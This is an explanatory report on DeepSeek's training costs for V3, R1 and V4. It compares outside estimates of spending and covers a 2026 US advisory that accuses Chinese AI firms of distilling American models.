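The confusion between V3 and R1 was still in print in June 2026. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* (2026) describes R1 as competitive with o1 "at a reported training cost of roughly $6 million", a fraction of what leading US laboratories had invested. That figure is for V3, and the article compares the cost of one training run with the investments of whole companies. It argues that engineering alone cannot explain China's apparent efficiency and that distillation from American models accounts for part of it, but some of that apparent efficiency comes from the mismatched comparison.

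In January 2026 an automated fact-checker made the opposite mistake and wrongly found that DeepSeek had not published a dollar figure. *DeepResearchEval* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the checker, which tests reports written by AI research tools. One such report put the cost of training DeepSeek-V3 at about $5.6 million, using "2,788M" GPU-hours. The checker correctly rejected the number of hours, which was a thousand times too high and would have cost $5.6 billion at $2 an hour. But it also rejected the dollar figure as a "community-derived estimate" that did not appear in DeepSeek's paper, although it is in the introduction.

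The checker had quoted a sentence about GPU-hours from the paper and taken the dollar figure from a post on the blogging site Medium. It may have read only the paper's abstract, which gives the hours but not the price. Wang and colleagues judged the verdict correct because of the error in the hours. They printed it as an example of the checker working well and did not correct the dollar claim.

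## What later estimates and disclosures added, 2025 to 2026

### Estimates of DeepSeek's total spending

DeepSeek had not disclosed its total spending, so outsiders estimated it from the number of chips they thought it had. A few weeks before the market panic, Nathan Lambert wrote in Interconnects that a year of DeepSeek's operations would cost closer to $500 million than to $5.5 million, and could easily exceed $1 billion in the United States. Most of this is hardware. Lambert cited estimates of 20,000 to 50,000 GPUs and thought that the chips alone, at $30,000 each, had probably cost more than $1 billion. Electricity and staff would each add $10 million or more a year.

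Those items add up to well under $500 million. Spread over four years, $1 billion of chips costs $250 million a year, so Lambert must have assumed more chips, a shorter life for them or costs he didn't list. He also counted the GPUs in "A100 equivalents" but priced them as H100s, which are about three times as fast and much more expensive. He admitted he didn't know what it costs to run a business in China. The estimate is reliable only to within an order of magnitude.

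On 31 January 2025, four days after the crash, the chip research firm SemiAnalysis published more specific numbers. It believed that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 Hopper GPUs, including 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s. The rest would be mostly H20s, which are weaker for training but which Nvidia could still sell to China. SemiAnalysis estimated that the servers cost about $1.6 billion and that operating them cost $944 million. If the operating cost covers four years, the total comes to about $640 million a year, not far from Lambert's figure. But the estimates aren't independent, because Lambert took his upper figure for the chips from Dylan Patel, who co-wrote the SemiAnalysis article.

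SemiAnalysis sells the detailed model behind these totals, so the public can't check them. It also wrote that DeepSeek had "orders for many more H20's", so it is unclear how many of the 50,000 chips had arrived. It was firmest about a smaller claim, saying it was "confident" that DeepSeek had spent more than $500 million on GPUs.

SemiAnalysis called the $6 million figure "wrong" and compared it to treating the cost of one part on a product's bill of materials as the cost of the whole product. That criticism is fair if the $6 million is taken as the cost of developing V3. But V3 didn't cost $1.6 billion either, because DeepSeek shared the chips with High-Flyer and the chips still had years of use left when V3 was finished. A fleet of 50,000 GPUs provides 438 million GPU-hours a year, and V3's final run used 0.6% of that. The fleet's size is not enough to work out how much of the rest went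 into preparing V3.

Research costs are just as hard to assign to one model. SemiAnalysis gave the example of multi-head latent attention, a technique that greatly reduces the memory a model needs while it answers. A DeepSeek team spent several months developing it for V2, and V3 also used it, so the share of that work charged to V3 depends on the accounting method.

A company's total spending should be compared with another company's total. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued that DeepSeek's total was "not vastly different" from that of American laboratories, because 50,000 chips would be within a factor of two or three of what they had. The gap with OpenAI was much wider in dollars. Epoch AI put OpenAI's 2024 spending on compute at nearly $7 billion, more than ten times what Lambert and SemiAnalysis suggest for DeepSeek.

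### What a comparable American model cost

Amodei made that argument in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, an essay from the week after R1's release, where he also disclosed that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost "a few $10M's to train". This is the closest thing to a like-for-like comparison, since it sets one model's training against another's and V3's testers compared it most often with Sonnet. If "a few $10M's" means $20 million to $40 million, Sonnet cost roughly four to seven times as much as V3. Karpathy's comparison with Llama had given a factor of eleven. Amodei did not say whether his figure was a rental price or whether it covered anything besides the final run.

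He then argued that a gap of this size was normal. He guessed that the cost of training a model of a given quality falls about fourfold a year. Anthropic had trained Sonnet nine to twelve months before he wrote, so an equally good model should by then have cost three to four times less. He also judged V3 to be worse than Sonnet, and thought the difference was worth another factor of two in training cost. Together, these factors would put a model about eight times cheaper than Sonnet "on trend", with no breakthrough needed. Strictly, he should have counted only the time until DeepSeek trained V3, which by his own dates was seven to ten months after Sonnet. That lowers the expected gap to between 4.5 and 6.5 times, and V3's cost still roughly fits his trend.

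The weak point is Amodei's guess of a fourfold improvement each year. His team published an estimate of 1.68 times a year in 2020, although it left out improvements in hardware and in how efficiently the hardware is run. At that rate, the expected gap would be only about threefold, and V3 would be ahead of the trend. SemiAnalysis also used four times a year, but for algorithmic progress alone. The factor of two for quality is the opinion of a rival's chief executive, though Mowshowitz, who had no model to sell, also ranked V3 below Sonnet.

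Amodei had an interest besides competing with DeepSeek, because he wrote the essay to defend US controls on exporting chips to China. A real breakthrough on restricted chips would have been awkward for his case. Still, he conceded more than he had to. He accepted the $6 million figure, adding only that outsiders could not verify the number of training tokens, and he called V3 "the real innovation", much more interesting as engineering than R1.

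### How much goes on experiments

Lambert based his guess that V3's experiments took two to four times the compute of its final run on his knowledge of how laboratories work. Epoch AI later estimated the same kind of split from companies' spending. According to press reports that Epoch AI used, OpenAI spent $3 billion on training compute in 2024, plus a further amount on research compute, which Epoch AI estimated at $2 billion. Epoch AI also estimated that the final runs of the models OpenAI released or announced over about a year cost only about $500 million. The rest went on experiments, synthetic data, basic research and models that OpenAI never released.

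*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, March 2026) repeated the exercise for two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai. Both had just listed their shares in Hong Kong and had to publish what they spent on research compute.

| Company | Period of spending | Research and development compute | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
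| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |

The denominators are fairly reliable for the Chinese companies but less so for OpenAI, whose figures come from documents shown to investors before the year was over. The numerators are all estimates. OpenAI's depends largely on one model, GPT-4.5, for which Epoch AI had to guess the size of the cluster (40,000 to 100,000 GPUs) and the length of the run (90 to 165 days). MiniMax's depends on a video model, Hailuo 02, and without the Hailuo models its share falls to about 12%.

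If DeepSeek's spending followed the same pattern, the $5.576 million for V3 would imply between $25 million and $58 million of research and development compute. Lambert's multiplier gives a total of roughly $17 million to $28 million, so the two estimates overlap only between $25 million and $28 million. Neither includes staff costs. Epoch AI's shares also cover a company's whole output over a year, and DeepSeek was working on R1 and other models at the same time as V3, so the $58 million figure probably includes the cost of some experiments for those models.

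DeepSeek could also have needed fewer experiments than OpenAI, because a company that follows others can learn which ideas work from their papers or their models' outputs. Denain and Wu looked for this effect and found that MiniMax's higher share fits it but Z.ai's doesn't. With data from only three companies, they drew no conclusion.

### What R1 added

DeepSeek disclosed the cost of R1's reasoning training in September 2025, eight months after the model's release, when *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version of the R1 paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025). The figures are in the paper's supplement. DeepSeek first trained R1-Zero, an experimental model that learned to reason by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training strengthens whatever led to the correct ones. This took about 198 hours on 512 H800s.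 Training R1 itself took about 80 hours on the same chips, and creating examples for fine-tuning took 5,000 GPU-hours. The total is 147,000 GPU-hours, or $294,000 at the same assumed $2 an hour.

Adding V3's pre-training and context extension brings R1's full training cost to about $5.86 million, so the "under $6 million" that journalists mistakenly gave for R1 in January turns out to be right. In September, Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* made a similar mistake in its subheading, which says that DeepSeek "made the market-shaking LLM for $300,000", although the article itself explains that the $294,000 comes on top of roughly $6 million for the base model.

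The sum leaves out the same kinds of costs as V3's. DeepSeek wrote that it prepared for R1 with experiments on a 30-billion-parameter model, using older A100 chips, but its cost table counts only H800 hours. The table also leaves out the unsuccessful attempts described in the supplement and the cost of people's work. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the version of the paper outside the journal, describes human annotators who checked reasoning examples that a model had written.

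Before the disclosure, Epoch AI had estimated that R1's reasoning training cost about $1 million and thought the true figure was as likely to be higher as lower. It expected the first stage to last seven to eight days, close to the disclosed 198 hours, but assumed a cluster of 2,048 GPUs where DeepSeek used 512. SemiAnalysis had argued that DeepSeek deliberately left the compute out of its original R1 paper because the amount would reveal that the company had more GPUs than it admitted. If the disclosed figures are accurate, R1 needed only a quarter of the cluster that DeepSeek had already described for V3, so reporting the compute would not have revealed any extra GPUs.

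### V4 has a low price and no published training cost

DeepSeek printed V3's cost table in the introduction to its technical report. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the report on the models DeepSeek previewed in April 2026, has no such table in its introduction and no section on training cost in its list of contents. It does give the size of the models. The larger, V4-Pro, has 1.6 trillion parameters, 49 billion of them active, and DeepSeek trained it on 33 trillion tokens.

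By the rule of thumb used for V3, pre-training V4-Pro took 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about three times V3's training compute. At V3's training speed and $2 per GPU-hour, that would cost about $16 million. The real figure could be quite different, since V4 has a new attention design and DeepSeek may have used other chips. Post-training probably took a larger share of the compute than it did for V3, where it used 5,000 GPU-hours, because DeepSeek trained separate specialist models for fields such as mathematics and coding, then distilled them into one.

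V4 made news for the price of using it. Fortune (2026) reported that DeepSeek would charge $3.48 per million output tokens for V4-Pro, against $30 for OpenAI's model and $25 for Anthropic's. In August, a research firm found that the smaller V4-Flash was more than 100 times cheaper to run on benchmark tests than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, according to AsiaOne's *DeepSeek's new AI model is by far the cheapest of well-known models* (2026).

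The price of using a model depends on how much computing each answer takes and how much profit the seller wants, so a low price is not evidence of a low training cost. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that, with a million tokens of input, V4-Pro needs 27% of the operations per token that V3.2 did. As for profit, Epoch AI put R1's price at about a thirtieth of o1's and thought OpenAI's markup explained most of the gap, while SemiAnalysis believed that DeepSeek was selling at cost to gain users. Franzen (2026), in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate*, reported that V4.1-Flash, released in September, costs twice as much to use at peak times as off-peak, although its training cost is the same in both cases.

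DeepSeek may publish better figures if it lists its shares. AsiaOne reported that the company was preparing for a possible listing, and MiniMax and Z.ai had to publish their compute spending when they listed.

### The distillation accusation

On 8 September 2026 the US National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. They accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models, including versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, on an industrial scale and against the owners' terms. They called DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure "misleading" because it leaves out "the true cost of the data" that DeepSeek obtained in this way. A footnote cites the V3 technical report.

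The agencies did not estimate that cost, which depends on whether they meant the market price of the text or what DeepSeek would have had to spend to produce equally good data itself. The market price is small. The agencies wrote that the six companies together had taken "billions of tokens" and gave no separate count for DeepSeek. At the $30 per million tokens that Fortune gave for OpenAI, ten billion tokens of output would cost $300,000, about as much as R1's reasoning training. Producing equally good data could have cost DeepSeek far more than $5.6 million, but that would be part of the development cost, and DeepSeek had already written that its figure left out research on data. The accusation, if true, matters most to someone who wants to know what it would cost to build V3 without American models to learn from.

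The models' release dates are a bigger problem for the agencies' case against the $5.576 million figure. The agencies named twelve American models that DeepSeek had distilled for R1 and V3 "between late 2024 and mid-2025". Only GPT-4 and GPT-4o had certainly come out before V3 did in December 2024; a third, which the agencies call "GPT-4 Mini", may have. Claude 3.7, the oldest of the four Claude models named, came out in February 2025, after both V3 and R1. DeepSeek updated both of its models during 2025, but the later American models could have been distilled only for those updates, which the figure never covered. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also falls outside the agencies' own period, since Anthropic released it at the end of September 2025.

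DeepSeek could still have used GPT-4 or GPT-4o for the original V3. Similar suspicions were circulating by January 2025, and DeepSeek answered some of them in the supplement to its Nature paper. It said V3's base model was trained only on ordinary web pages and e-books, with no synthetic data. It acknowledged that some of those pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so V3 may have learned from them indirectly, but said it had not intentionally included such text in the final phase of pre-training. Lambert had pointed out in Interconnects that such text is hard to filter out, and a developer may not try very hard if the text improves the model.

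DeepSeek also told the journal's referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, told Scientific American that this rebuttal was as convincing as any publication could make it. Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, who refereed the paper, could not be completely sure, but other laboratories' attempts to repeat the work suggested to him that DeepSeek's method was good enough without OpenAI's examples. These statements answer only part of the advisory, because they concern V3's pre-training and R1's reasoning. The agencies also listed models from Anthropic, Google and xAI, and skills such as legal work and creative writing, which a developer could teach in post-training.

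Liu Chang, a spokesman for the Chinese embassy, called the advisory's allegations a deliberate attack on China's AI development, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. Stan (2026) reported in *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* that China's foreign ministry dismissed them as "unfounded accusations and smears". Neither DeepSeek nor the other five companies responded to requests for comment.
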